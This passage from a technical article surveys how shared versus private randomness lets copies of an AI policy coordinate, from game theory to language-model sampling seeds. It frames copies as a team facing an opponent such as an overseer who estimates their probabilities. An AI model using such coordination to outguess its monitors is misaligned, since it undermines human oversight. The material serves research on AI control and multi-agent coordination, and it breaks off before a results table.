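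Whether the processors can elect a leader depends on how they communicate. When they all post anonymously to one message board, they can elect one if and only if at least one processor has a random source that it shares with no other. Two processors with the same source draw the same bits and read the same board, so they always stay in the same state, and neither can become the only leader. A processor with its own source eventually posts something that no other processor has posted, and the others can then recognize it as the leader.

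An election is possible in more cases when pairs of processors have private channels. Each processor numbers its own channels and can use the numbers to tell its neighbours apart. Suppose n₁ processors share the first source, n₂ share the second, and so on. An election is possible for every numbering of the channels if and only if the greatest common divisor of n₁, n₂, … is 1.

| Processors per source | Message board | Private channels, any numbering |
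|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Possible | Possible |
| 1, 4 | Possible | Possible |
| 2, 3 | Impossible | Possible |
| 2, 4 | Impossible | Not guaranteed |
| 5 | Impossible | Not guaranteed |

With groups of 2 and 3, the channels let the two processors that have the first source pair up with two of the three that have the second. The matched members of the larger group drop out, and the one left over becomes the leader. In general, the processors repeat this matching, and the group sizes shrink as the numbers do in Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. With groups of 2 and 4, the first round leaves 2 and 2, and the next leaves 2 and 0. Some channel numberings keep the processors in identical pairs however long they run.

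Shared sources also arise by accident, because computers usually get their random bits from pseudorandom generators, which are deterministic. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a case in which more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in remotely. In another, one in 172 of the RSA certificates found online had a key that shared a factor with another key, which is enough to break both. Six copies running on three seeds, two to a seed, could never elect a leader on a message board, even though each copy's bits would look random. Adding a seventh copy with its own seed would make an election possible.

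Patil and colleagues trained agents that break symmetry in a similar way, by broadcasting random numbers. Their test, the XOR game, rewards the agents only if they all choose different actions. Teams of three agents with three actions succeeded every time, as did the pairs described earlier. Under most of the other training methods, agents that sampled their actions only reached the highest success rates possible with private draws, 50% for two agents and 22% for three. The agents never succeeded when each one took its most probable action instead.

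After the broadcast, every agent sees all the numbers and knows which is its own, so the numbers serve as both a common signal and temporary labels. This lets the agents exceed the limits on private draws. Random noise without a ranking doesn't have this effect. When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, success fell back to 50% and 22%.

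The method also has limits. Agents that had trained in pairs with three actions failed every time a third agent joined them. With five agents, training did not converge, probably because random play earns the reward only about 4% of the time, so the agents have little to learn from. The ranking made little difference in a food-gathering task because the agents' different locations and the food's random reappearance already gave them different inputs.

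### Copies with different interests

Everything so far assumes a common payoff. When copies act for people with different interests, a common signal can make all of them better off even if they have separate strategies and no opponent outside the group. Aumann (1974) showed this in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, and a review with the same title by Forges and Ray (2024) works through one of his examples. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

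| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Centre | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the best Nash equilibrium, where the players randomize independently, each expects a payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. Suppose instead that a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 learns only whether it picked C. Player 1 plays Bottom after A and Top otherwise, while player 2 plays Right after C and Left otherwise. The outcomes are (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7), each a third of the time, so each player expects 5.

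Neither player gains by departing from this plan. If player 1 learns that the device did not pick A, player 2 is equally likely to play Left or Right. Top then earns player 1 an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while Bottom earns 3.5 and Centre earns 1.5. If player 1 learns that the device picked A, player 2 will play Left, and Bottom is the best reply. The same reasoning applies to player 2, because the game is symmetric. The plan works only because the signal is partly hidden. If player 1 knew that the device had picked B, it would switch to Bottom and earn 7 instead of 6.

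Aumann's correlated equilibrium makes this condition general. Let p be the probability that a mediator recommends each combination of actions, with each player seeing only its own recommendation. Then p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action a and every alternative b,

sum over the others' actions c of p(a, c) × uᵢ(a, c) ≥ sum over c of p(a, c) × uᵢ(b, c)

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. Obeying must be at least as good as departing, given what the recommendation reveals. These inequalities are the incentive constraints.

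A team needs no such constraints, because its best plan already satisfies them. If one member could raise its own payoff by ignoring an instruction, doing so would raise everyone's payoff, so the plan wasn't the team's best. Emmons and colleagues credit this point to Marschak and Radner. A team can therefore just search for the plan with the highest expected payoff, whereas copies with opposed interests must also check that each copy would follow the plan.

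Committing to a device before seeing its instructions can relax the constraints. Forges and Ray describe a game, due to Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial, whose only correlated equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. If both players obeyed a certain device, each would get 4 on average, but a player who has seen the device's instruction sometimes prefers to disobey. If the players must instead decide, before seeing any instruction, whether to let the device choose for them, each does best to accept if the other does, because choosing for itself would give it at most 8/3 on average.

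### Programs that simulate each other

In a program game, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player commits to a strategy by submitting a program that reads the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two exact copies of this program cooperate, but even a trivial difference in their code makes both defect. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study programs that instead run each other to determine what they do. They note that the programs could be prompts that people write and language models interpret.

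The difficulty is infinite regress, in which each program simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Caspar Oesterheld earlier solved this for two players with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. Sooner or later one of the nested programs cooperates outright, which ends the chain. With three players, each program must simulate two others, so every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.1, the average is 1.8, and the simulations may multiply forever.

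A shared random sequence solves this. All programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, and gives them the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs therefore get smaller counts, so every chain of simulations ends. A program can't determine from its list whether it is real or simulated, just as a player in a repeated game may not know whether the current round is the last.

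The simulations give each program a history of what all the others did at earlier steps, so it can punish those that defected. Cooper and colleagues use a three-player game to show why that history matters. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate by giving everyone 3 points or defect by taking 8 for themselves, and player 1 can move 3 points from one of them to the other. If all cooperate, each gets 6. If player 2 defects first, it gets 11 if it goes unpunished, 8 if player 1 penalizes it, and 5 if player 3 also retaliates by defecting, so only the two punishments together deter it. But if player 1 simulates just one opponent, chosen at random, and sees player 2 defect, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was retaliating against player 3.

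Cooper and colleagues prove what game theorists call a folk theorem for programs that use the shared sequence. The programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach with correlated actions, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it to by acting independently. The programs stop with probability 1, but the expected running time of their basic form is infinite when ε is small, because the number of simulations grows exponentially with the count.

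If each program has only a private random sequence, simulation can still sustain cooperation in the three-player game. In that game, each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action, and Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all such games. In other games, simulation without shared randomness cannot reach every payoff that Tennenholtz's programs can. His programs don't need shared randomness because they compare source code instead of running it. Exactly which payoffs simulation can reach without shared randomness is still an open question.

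## Copies that play as a team against an opponent

Randomness can help a team a great deal against an opponent who tries to predict its actions. Without an opponent, randomness gains nothing for a team whose members can follow separate strategies. Game theorists usually assume that the opponent knows the team's strategy, including its probabilities, but can't see the random draws. The opponent then picks the reply that is worst for the team. This assumption suits copies of an AI policy, because anyone who can run the same model many times, such as an overseer, can estimate its probabilities.

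### Matching pennies for a team

In matching pennies, a player and an opponent each say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment, and the player wins if their calls match. A player who always says heads loses every time to an opponent who knows this, but one who tosses a fair coin wins half the time, whatever the opponent does.

Brice and colleagues begin *Dicey Games* with a team game in which each player says heads or tails, and the team wins only if all its members and the opponent say the same thing. Suppose the team has two members who randomize privately, saying heads with probabilities p and q. They win with probability pq if the opponent says heads and (1 − p)(1 − q) if it says tails. The product of these two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of the two is at most 1/4. If each member tosses a fair coin, the team wins with probability 1/4 whatever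 the opponent says.

If the members share one fair coin, they always agree and win half the time. No team can guarantee more, because the chances that all members say heads and that all say tails add up to at most 1. With a third member, a team with private coins can guarantee only a 1/8 chance of winning, while a team with a shared coin can still guarantee 1/2. Copies of one policy can reach all these values without labels, because every member follows the same rule.

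The common coin helps because the opponent must choose a single reply to two possible plans. If the opponent could see the coin, it would reply to each plan separately and win every time. Shared randomness that the opponent can see never helps, because the team could do as well by always playing its best single plan.

It also matters who commits first. If the opponent had to commit first, both members could say whichever side it was more likely to choose and win at least half the time without any randomness. When a single player faces an opponent, John von Neumann's minimax theorem makes the order irrelevant. But the theorem requires a convex set of strategies, and the joint behaviours that private draws allow don't form one. A team with private coins can therefore guarantee winning only 1/4 of the time if it commits first, compared with 1/2 if it commits second. With a common coin, the team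 can act as a single player, so the order no longer matters.

### Team-maxmin values

The general measure of what a team can guarantee with private draws comes from von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. Suppose there are n players, of whom n − 1 form the team and one is the opponent. Write a for the team's joint action, b for the opponent's action, U(a, b) for the team's payoff and sᵢ(aᵢ) for the probability that member i takes action aᵢ. Then

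team-maxmin value = max over s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ of min over b of [sum over a of s₁(a₁) × … × sₙ₋₁(aₙ₋₁) × U(a, b)]

With a common signal, the team can choose any probability distribution p over its joint actions, so the product gives way to p(a):

correlated value = max over p of min over b of [sum over a of p(a) × U(a, b)]

The correlated value is never lower, because the team could still choose a p that is a product.

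A team strategy that reaches the team-maxmin value is always part of a Nash equilibrium, and no Nash equilibrium is better for the team. Other equilibria can be much worse. If both members always say heads and the opponent always says tails, the team never wins, and neither member can change this alone. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar example to show that the best equilibrium can be worth infinitely many times as much to the team as the worst.

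### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico and colleagues define the price of uncorrelation as the correlated value divided by the team-maxmin value, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if each player has m actions, the price is at most

m^(n − 2)

and that some games reach this limit. In their example, the team gets 1 if all its members choose the same action as the opponent, and 0 otherwise. With a common signal, the members jointly pick one of the m actions at random and win with probability 1/m. With private draws, the best they can do is pick uniformly and independently, which wins with probability 1/m^(n − 1). Two members with ten actions each guarantee 0.1 with a common signal and 0.01 without one. Five members guarantee 0.1 and 0.00001, so the price is 10,000.

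To prove that the team never loses more than this, Basilico and colleagues turn the best correlated strategy p into a private one. Member 1 takes each of its actions with the marginal probability that it has under p. Every other member picks uniformly from the actions that it sometimes takes under p. For any joint action a with probability p(a) > 0 under p, member 1 plays its part of a with probability at least p(a), and each of the other n − 2 members plays its part with probability at least 1/m. The joint action therefore has probability at least p(a)/m^(n − 2). Since no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least 1/m^(n − 2) of its guaranteed payoff against every reply by the opponent.

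The members other than the first may have to change their marginal probabilities considerably. Suppose two members have two actions each, and under p they take a rare action together 1% of the time and never take it separately. If both kept their marginal probabilities but drew privately, they would take the rare action together once in 10,000 trials. In the construction, the second member takes it half the time, so they take it together once in 200 trials. The bound, which is a factor of 2 for this game, no longer applies if something outside the game holds each copy to 1%. A common signal would then make the joint action 100 times as frequent as private draws would.

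Teams seem rarely to lose much from a lack of correlation in games with random payoffs. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games for each of many combinations of team size and number of actions, with two to four team members. The average ratio of the team's value with correlation to its value without stayed close to 1. For two members it fell to about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. A random payoff is usually well above 0, so a team that misses its intended joint action still earns something, whereas in matching pennies it earns nothing. The ratio also varied between types of game, and in models of firms competing on price, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions increased.

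The price is also smaller when the opponent can only hinder the team. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, consider a team that must cross a road network while interceptors raise the cost of some roads. In the simplest case there are m parallel roads and one interceptor. The team pays 1 for each road that any member uses, plus a surcharge if the interceptor is on it. With a common signal, everyone takes the same random road. With private draws, k members spread over several roads, and the expected cost is higher by a factor of

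m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^k)

The ratio is about 4.1 for five members and ten roads, compared with 10,000 in the matching game with five members and ten actions. On any network, the ratio grows at most in proportion to the number of members.

### Finding the best strategy

A common signal also makes the team's best strategy easier to compute. The team chooses the probability p(a) of each joint action a to maximize its guaranteed payoff v. For each opponent action b, v can be at most the sum over a of p(a) × U(a, b), and the probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1. These conditions are linear, so standard linear programming solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. But the table can be huge, since ten members with ten actions each have 10 billion joint actions.

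With private draws, each p(a) becomes a product of the members' probabilities. The conditions become polynomials of degree n − 1, and the problem is no longer convex. One approach is to fix every member's strategy but one, solve a linear program for the remaining member, and repeat. This can get stuck. For example, if both members start by always saying heads in matching pennies, changing one member's strategy never raises the guarantee above 0. Starting from many strategies helps. Basilico and colleagues found that, with many starting points, this method came very close to the best known solutions for two members. General-purpose optimization software usually found the exact solution within an hour for two members with up to 15 actions each.

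*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that computing a team-maxmin equilibrium is FNP-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Finding some approximate Nash equilibrium is much easier, but that equilibrium may be worth far less to the team. The exact solution can also require irrational probabilities, as in the paper's example of a game between a two-member team and an opponent, where the only Nash equilibrium is irrational.

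An opponent can force separate team members to behave like copies of one policy. *Dicey Games*, by Brice and colleagues, uses a simple version of this method. For each action i, the opponent has two replies. Under one, the team gets 1 if only the second member takes action i, −1 if only the first does, and 0 otherwise. Under the other, the signs are reversed. If the first member takes action i with probability x and the second with probability y, the expected payoffs are y − x and x − y. One of these is negative unless x = y, so to guarantee at least 0, the two members must have the same probability of taking each action.

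### Signals before play and messages during it

In a game with several moves, team members may also be able to communicate as they play. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) distinguishes two devices that a team might use. A correlation device randomly selects a complete plan for each member before the game starts. A plan can make a member's actions depend on what the member sees, but the device receives no information during play. A random seed given to copies in advance works this way. A communication device receives reports from the members during play and recommends actions based on them.

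Celli and Gatti compare the two in a game with a spy. The opponent picks one of m options. The spy, a team member, sees the choice but takes no action. The other members don't see it, and the team gets 1 if they all pick the same option as the opponent and 0 otherwise. The n players include the spy and the opponent.

| What the team has | Guaranteed payoff | With two acting members and ten options |
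|---|---|---|
| Messages during play | 1 | 1 |
| A common signal before play | 1/m | 0.1 |
| Neither | 1/m^(n − 2) | 0.01 |

The common signal raises the payoff from 0.01 to 0.1 by making the acting members agree. The rise from 0.1 to 1 comes from information about the opponent's choice, which no random signal can supply.

Messages during play also simplify the team's calculations. Members who pool their observations act like one player who remembers everything, and Celli and Gatti give a polynomial-time method for finding their best strategy. With only a signal before play, the problem is FNP-hard, although it is a linear program in games with a single simultaneous move. The number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and because the members know different things, the team resembles one player with imperfect recall. Celli and Gatti prove that an optimal signal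 can be limited to a number of joint plans that grows only linearly with the size of the game, but finding those plans is hard.

### Sharing among some members

A random source may reach only some members of a team. *Dicey Games* models each source as a die, a random number between 0 and 1 that certain members see and the opponent doesn't. Suppose three members, A, B and C, play matching pennies. If only A and B share a die, they can always agree and act as one member. C chooses separately, so the team wins with probability 1/4, the same as a team of two members with private coins.

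Suppose each pair of members shares its own die. A and B see x, B and C see y, and C and A see z, so each member sees two numbers. In the best strategy, each member says heads if both its numbers are above a threshold α, and tails otherwise.

All three say heads when all three dice are above α, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three say tails when each of them sees at least one low number. A single low die isn't enough, because one member doesn't see it, but any two low dice are. The probability that at least two dice are low is 3α²(1 − α) + α³, or 3α² − 2α³. The opponent will pick the less likely of the two outcomes, so the team sets them equal:

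(1 − α)³ = 3α² − 2α³, which simplifies to α³ − 3α + 1 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is α ≈ 0.3473, and the team wins with probability about 0.278 whatever the opponent says. All three members follow the same rule, so copies of one policy can use it without labels.

To prove that no strategy does better, Brice and colleagues start with an arbitrary strategy and simplify it one die at a time. Each value of x gives a probability of all heads and a probability of all tails, which they plot as a point in the plane. The strategy's overall result is an average of these points. Some mixture of only two of them is at least as good on both measures, so the members can divide the range of x into two intervals and treat all values in the same interval alike. The same step works for y and z. This leaves a finite number of patterns, and the best of them, computed with a solver, wins with probability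 about 0.278. In general, if the opponent has k actions, the team never needs to divide a die's range into more than k intervals.

The benefit of pairwise dice shrinks as the team grows. With four members there are six dice, but the best strategy uses only two. The members split into two pairs, and each pair uses its own die to agree. With five members, one pair does this while the other three members use the threshold strategy.

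| Team members | Private coins | A separate die for every pair | One die for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.278 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.139 | 1/2 |

Brice and colleagues conjecture that dividing the team into pairs, with one group of three if the number of members is odd, is always optimal, and they have checked this for up to seven members. If they are right, the team's chance of winning halves each time it adds two members, even though each member shares a die with every other member. The team would have a much better chance with a single die that everyone sees.

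Finding the best way to use partly shared randomness can be extremely hard. Deciding whether the team can guarantee a given payoff in an arbitrary game of this kind is NEXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case.

### Repeated attempts with private coins

With private coins, a team may do better over several attempts than in a single round, depending on what happens when its members fail to coordinate. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots trying to move an object past a sliding door. In each round, each robot pushes left or right, and the opponent opens one side. The robots succeed if both push towards the open side, and they can try again if both push towards the closed side. If they push in different directions, the object breaks and they lose.

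With a common coin, the robots never disagree and have a 1/2 chance of success in each round, so they eventually succeed with probability 1. With private fair coins, in each round they succeed with probability 1/4, try again with probability 1/4, and end up with a broken object with probability 1/2. Their overall chance of success is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2), or 1/3, and no other private strategy guarantees more.

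*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes another game, in which private coins are nearly as good as a common one. Two robots try to get past a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the opponent scans one of them. A robot that crosses alone succeeds if the opponent scans the other one, and otherwise the team can try again. If both cross, they collide and lose.

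Suppose each robot crosses with a small probability ε. Whichever robot the opponent scans, the team succeeds in a given round with probability ε(1 − ε) and loses with probability ε². Its overall chance of success is

ε(1 − ε) / [ε(1 − ε) + ε²] = 1 − ε

If ε is 0.01, the team succeeds 99% of the time but needs 100 rounds on average. With private coins, the robots can get as close to certainty as they like by waiting longer, but they never reach it. If they have labels, they can use a common coin to choose which of them crosses, and they then succeed with certainty in two rounds on average. Identical copies with only a common signal would never succeed, because they would always cross together or hide together.

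The results differ because different things count as failure. At the guarded door, the robots collide only if both take a rare action in the same round, and making the action rarer reduces collisions much faster than successes. At the sliding door, the robots must match to succeed, and they can't make mismatches rare without becoming predictable.

In both kinds of game, members who draw privately don't need to remember earlier rounds. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* proves that if some strategy beats a given probability of success, a strategy that depends only on the current state does too. But if the opponent can't use memory, the team can benefit from watching it for a while to learn its habits.

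Deciding whether a team with private coins can succeed with certainty is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether it can get arbitrarily close. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time when the team shares a coin. The hardness proof uses a game based on the problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. In each round, each of the two team members names a point and a number from 1 to k, and the opponent picks a pair of numbers. If the members' numbers don't match the opponent's pair, they play another round. If the numbers match, the team wins if the two points are identical when the numbers are equal, or linked when the numbers differ, and loses otherwise. With private coins, the members can win with certainty only if they agree beforehand on k points that are all linked. With a shared coin, they need only one link, because they can choose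 new compatible answers in each round.

### Coordinating under noise

Shared randomness can also help two players who have no opponent, if they want a guarantee that holds in every possible situation. Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2018), gives an example in *Buridan's ass in coordination games* where two players each choose X or Y. Each player gets 1 if both choose X, u if both choose Y, and 0 if they choose differently, where u is a number between 0 and 2. Neither player sees u exactly, but each gets an observation drawn independently and uniformly between u − ε and u + ε.

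The obvious rule, choosing Y if the observation is above 1, fails when u is 1 because each observation is then equally likely to fall on either side of 1. The players choose differently half the time and get only 0.5 on average. Two copies of one policy could face this problem whenever their inputs differ slightly.

If the players choose independently, no pair of policies can guarantee more than max(1, u) − 0.5 for every u. Let t(u) be the probability that player 1 chooses Y when the true value is u. A small change in u barely changes the distribution of observations, so t is continuous. If t(0) is at least 1/2, the players get at most 0.5 out of a possible 1 when u is 0. If t(2) is at most 1/2, they get at most 1.5 out of a possible 2 when u is 2. Otherwise, t(u) equals 1/2 for some u between 0 and 2. At that value the players match exactly half the time, whatever player 2 does, so they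 lose at least half of max(1, u), which is at least 0.5.

With a common random number R between 0 and 1, both players can use a rule that changes gradually. Each computes a probability f from its observation v,

f(v) = (v − 1 + √ε) / (2√ε)

and chooses Y if R is below f(v). As v rises from 1 − √ε to 1 + √ε, f rises from 0 to 1. The players' observations differ by at most 2ε, so their values of f differ by at most √ε. They choose differently only if R falls between the two values, which happens with probability at most √ε. They may sometimes agree on the worse option, but only when u is close to 1 and the options are almost equally good. Their expected payoff is at least max(1, u) − 2√ε − ε for every u. If ε is 0.0001, they lose at most about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for independent choices. The method extends to any game with finitely many actions in which all players receive the same payoff.

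A commenter on jessicata's post, gjm, objected that R helps mainly because the players share something that a hypothetical adversary who chooses u can't see, rather than because R is random. If nobody chooses u to hurt them, the players should care about their average payoff over likely values of u, and they can then fix R in advance, as any team without an opponent can. Extremely cautious players might also insist on a guarantee for the worst value of R, and then R wouldn't help at all.

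jessicata accepted most of this, but other commenters gave reasons to want a worst-case guarantee even without a literal adversary. Paul Christiano argued that the true distribution of environments is usually far too complicated to specify, so a designer may want an algorithm that works without knowing it. Wei Dai suggested that players should give some weight to environments that happen to search through their decision rule and return its worst input. Fixing R at 0.5 beforehand would not give the same guarantee, because it restores the obvious rule, which fails when u is 1.

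The objection is right that secrecy is necessary, but it isn't enough, because private coins are also secret and can't provide the guarantee. The players need a shared number that is independent of u. A fixed secret number could work for one game if whatever determines u doesn't depend on it. Over many games, though, an adversary could infer that number from the players' choices and pick u to exploit it. If the players draw a new random number for each game, the adversary can't use their past choices to infer the next number.

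## Where a language model's randomness comes from

A language model's neural network computes a score for every token that could come next, without making any random draws. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then picks one token. Whether two copies draw privately or share a signal therefore depends on the sampler and on the server that runs it.

### One token, step by step

Suppose a copy must answer "yes" or "no", each of which is a single token. The sampler takes the network's score sᵢ for each token, divides it by the temperature T, and converts the results to probabilities:

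P(token i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / (sum over all tokens j of e^(sⱼ/T))

The sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The network then computes new scores from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end of the text.

If "no" scores 4.595 and "yes" scores 0, the odds against "yes" are 99 to 1 at temperature 1, so its probability is 1%. Dividing the scores by the temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At temperature 0.5 they become 99², or 9,801 to 1, and at temperature 2 they become √99, or about 10 to 1.

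| Temperature | One copy says "yes" | Both say "yes", private draws | Both say "yes", common signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 1 in 96 million | 1 in 9,802 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 9% | 1 in 120 | 1 in 11 |

Temperature changes each copy's probability of answering "yes", but whether the copies' answers are correlated depends on whether they share a random draw. A lower temperature makes a joint "yes" rarer with either shared or private draws, but it doesn't make correlated copies independent.

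The effect of temperature also depends on how likely the other tokens are. If "yes" were one of 100 equally likely tokens, its probability would be 1% at every temperature. Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before they draw. One common rule, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen value (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024, *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*). If that value is 0.95, "no" alone exceeds it at temperature 1, so the copy never says "yes".

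### Equal seeds and shared noise

A model's probabilities don't settle how the sampler makes its draw, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) points out. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, most modern software for running language models uses the Gumbel-max method. For each token i, the sampler draws a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, turns it into noise, and picks the token with the largest value of

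sᵢ/T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) gives an equivalent rule that makes it easier to see why this works. The sampler picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability. If this value is the time in minutes at which a token's alarm clock rings, the clock for a token with probability 0.99 rings after about 1 minute on average, and the clock for a token with probability 0.01 after 100 minutes. Each token's clock rings first with probability exactly pᵢ.

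The computer generates every uᵢ from a seed. If two copies have the same seed and the same input, they compute the same scores and add the same noise, so they pick the same token. Every later token matches for the same reason, so the two outputs are identical, barring rounding errors. The shared seed serves as the common signal w.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares models by running them with the same random seeds. If an evaluator unknowingly tests two identical models with separate seeds, one will sometimes look better by luck, whereas equal seeds make them give the same answers. Sharing seeds changes the joint distribution of the outputs but not each model's own distribution. On several benchmarks, it reduced the number of samples needed for the comparison by up to 75%.

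Shared noise also correlates copies whose inputs differ, as long as both copies use the same noise at the moment of decision. Daliri and colleagues calculate how often two parties with probabilities p and q pick the same item:

P(match) = sum over j of 1 / [sum over i of max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)]

where j runs over the items that both could pick. Suppose one copy's input gives "yes" a probability of 1% and the other's gives it 2%. With shared noise, both say "yes" 1% of the time, because the second copy says "yes" whenever the first does. With private draws, both say it only 0.02% of the time.

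The copies match less often as their probabilities differ more. Let D be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no possible outcomes. The copies match with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D), and no method can guarantee more for every pair of distributions unless the copies communicate. The guaranteed probability is about 82% when D is 0.1 and 33% when D is 0.5.

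How often the copies match also depends on the sampling method. Suppose one copy chooses between A and B with equal probability, and the other chooses among A, B and C with equal probability. Private draws match a third of the time. Shared Gumbel noise matches two thirds of the time. A simpler sampler might draw one number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into consecutive intervals for A, B and C. If the copies shared this number, they would match half the time. Each copy's marginal probabilities are the same under all three methods.

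In practice, copies with equal seeds soon stop using the same noise for the same decision, because the generator supplies new noise for every token. A copy that has written 200 tokens of reasoning before its answer uses different noise for that answer than a copy that has written 300. Chatzi and colleagues avoided this problem by saving the generator's state at every token when they studied how a text would have continued if one word had been different. If they had restarted from the original seed partway through, the noise would not have matched the noise first used at those positions. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays stored noise after changing the score requested in the prompt, to produce a better or worse version of a student's essay that still resembles the original.

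Karvonen and colleagues measured how often copies of a model choose the same token at temperature 1, so that customers could check that a provider was running the model it advertised. They generated texts with three models and had a reference copy choose each token again, given the same preceding text. With equal seeds, 95% to nearly 100% of the tokens matched, even across different chips and software. With different seeds, 76% to 85% still matched, because most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain. But if each token matched independently at the different-seed rates, ten in a row would match only 6% to 20% of the time, and after the first mismatch the copies would be continuing different texts.

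### Temperature zero on a real server

At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the token with the highest score, so it makes no random draw. Identical requests can still get different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

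Servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no individual user can see or control. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Horace He argues that this isn't the cause, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests repeats its calculations exactly.

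Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" while 8 said "New York City". When He replaced the model's calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacements were slower, and in a separate speed test they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

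Rounding can change a choice only when the two best tokens have almost equal scores, so a copy that strongly prefers "no" will still say "no". When the scores are that close, two identical requests in the same batch might get the same rounding errors, which would make server load a weak common signal. The experiment did not test this.

### How commercial services set seeds

OpenAI began letting customers specify a seed in 2023, but its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the results only as "(mostly) consistent outputs". Customers also have to check a fingerprint that identifies the model weights and server configuration. OpenAI expected this fingerprint to change a few times a year. Microsoft offers the same setting on a best-effort basis and warns that responses to repeated requests are less likely to match when the customer allows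 longer answers.

OpenAI may be phasing out the seed setting. It has archived its guide, and a user on its developer forum reports in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the chat interface now marks the seed as deprecated. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, the available settings also differ between models.

Less is known about requests that specify no seed, because providers don't disclose all their sampler settings. Repeated requests to commercial models usually get differently worded answers, so the providers can't be using one fixed seed for everyone. A server could still occasionally give two simultaneous requests the same seed, and a customer who saw only one of the answers wouldn't notice.

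### Random wording and fixed decisions

Different seeds produce different words, but not necessarily different decisions. A model that reasons before it answers draws hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning r and then an action a. The probability of the action is an average over everything the model might have written:

P(a | x) = sum over r of P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

If every line of reasoning the model is likely to produce leads to "no", the model outputs "no" every time, however much the reasoning varies. Two copies with private seeds then write different texts but make the same choice. Evidence that draws are private, such as varied wording, is therefore only weak evidence that decisions vary.

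In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested how much language models' decisions vary. The experiments used three models that anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). In one task, Foster asked the model to choose between two letters, picking one of them with a stated probability. Foster used nine probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100 and started a new conversation for each decision. In some runs the model could call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and it could use the number in any way or ignore it.

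The table gives the results when the models reasoned first. The average error is the gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the observed frequency, averaged over the nine probabilities.

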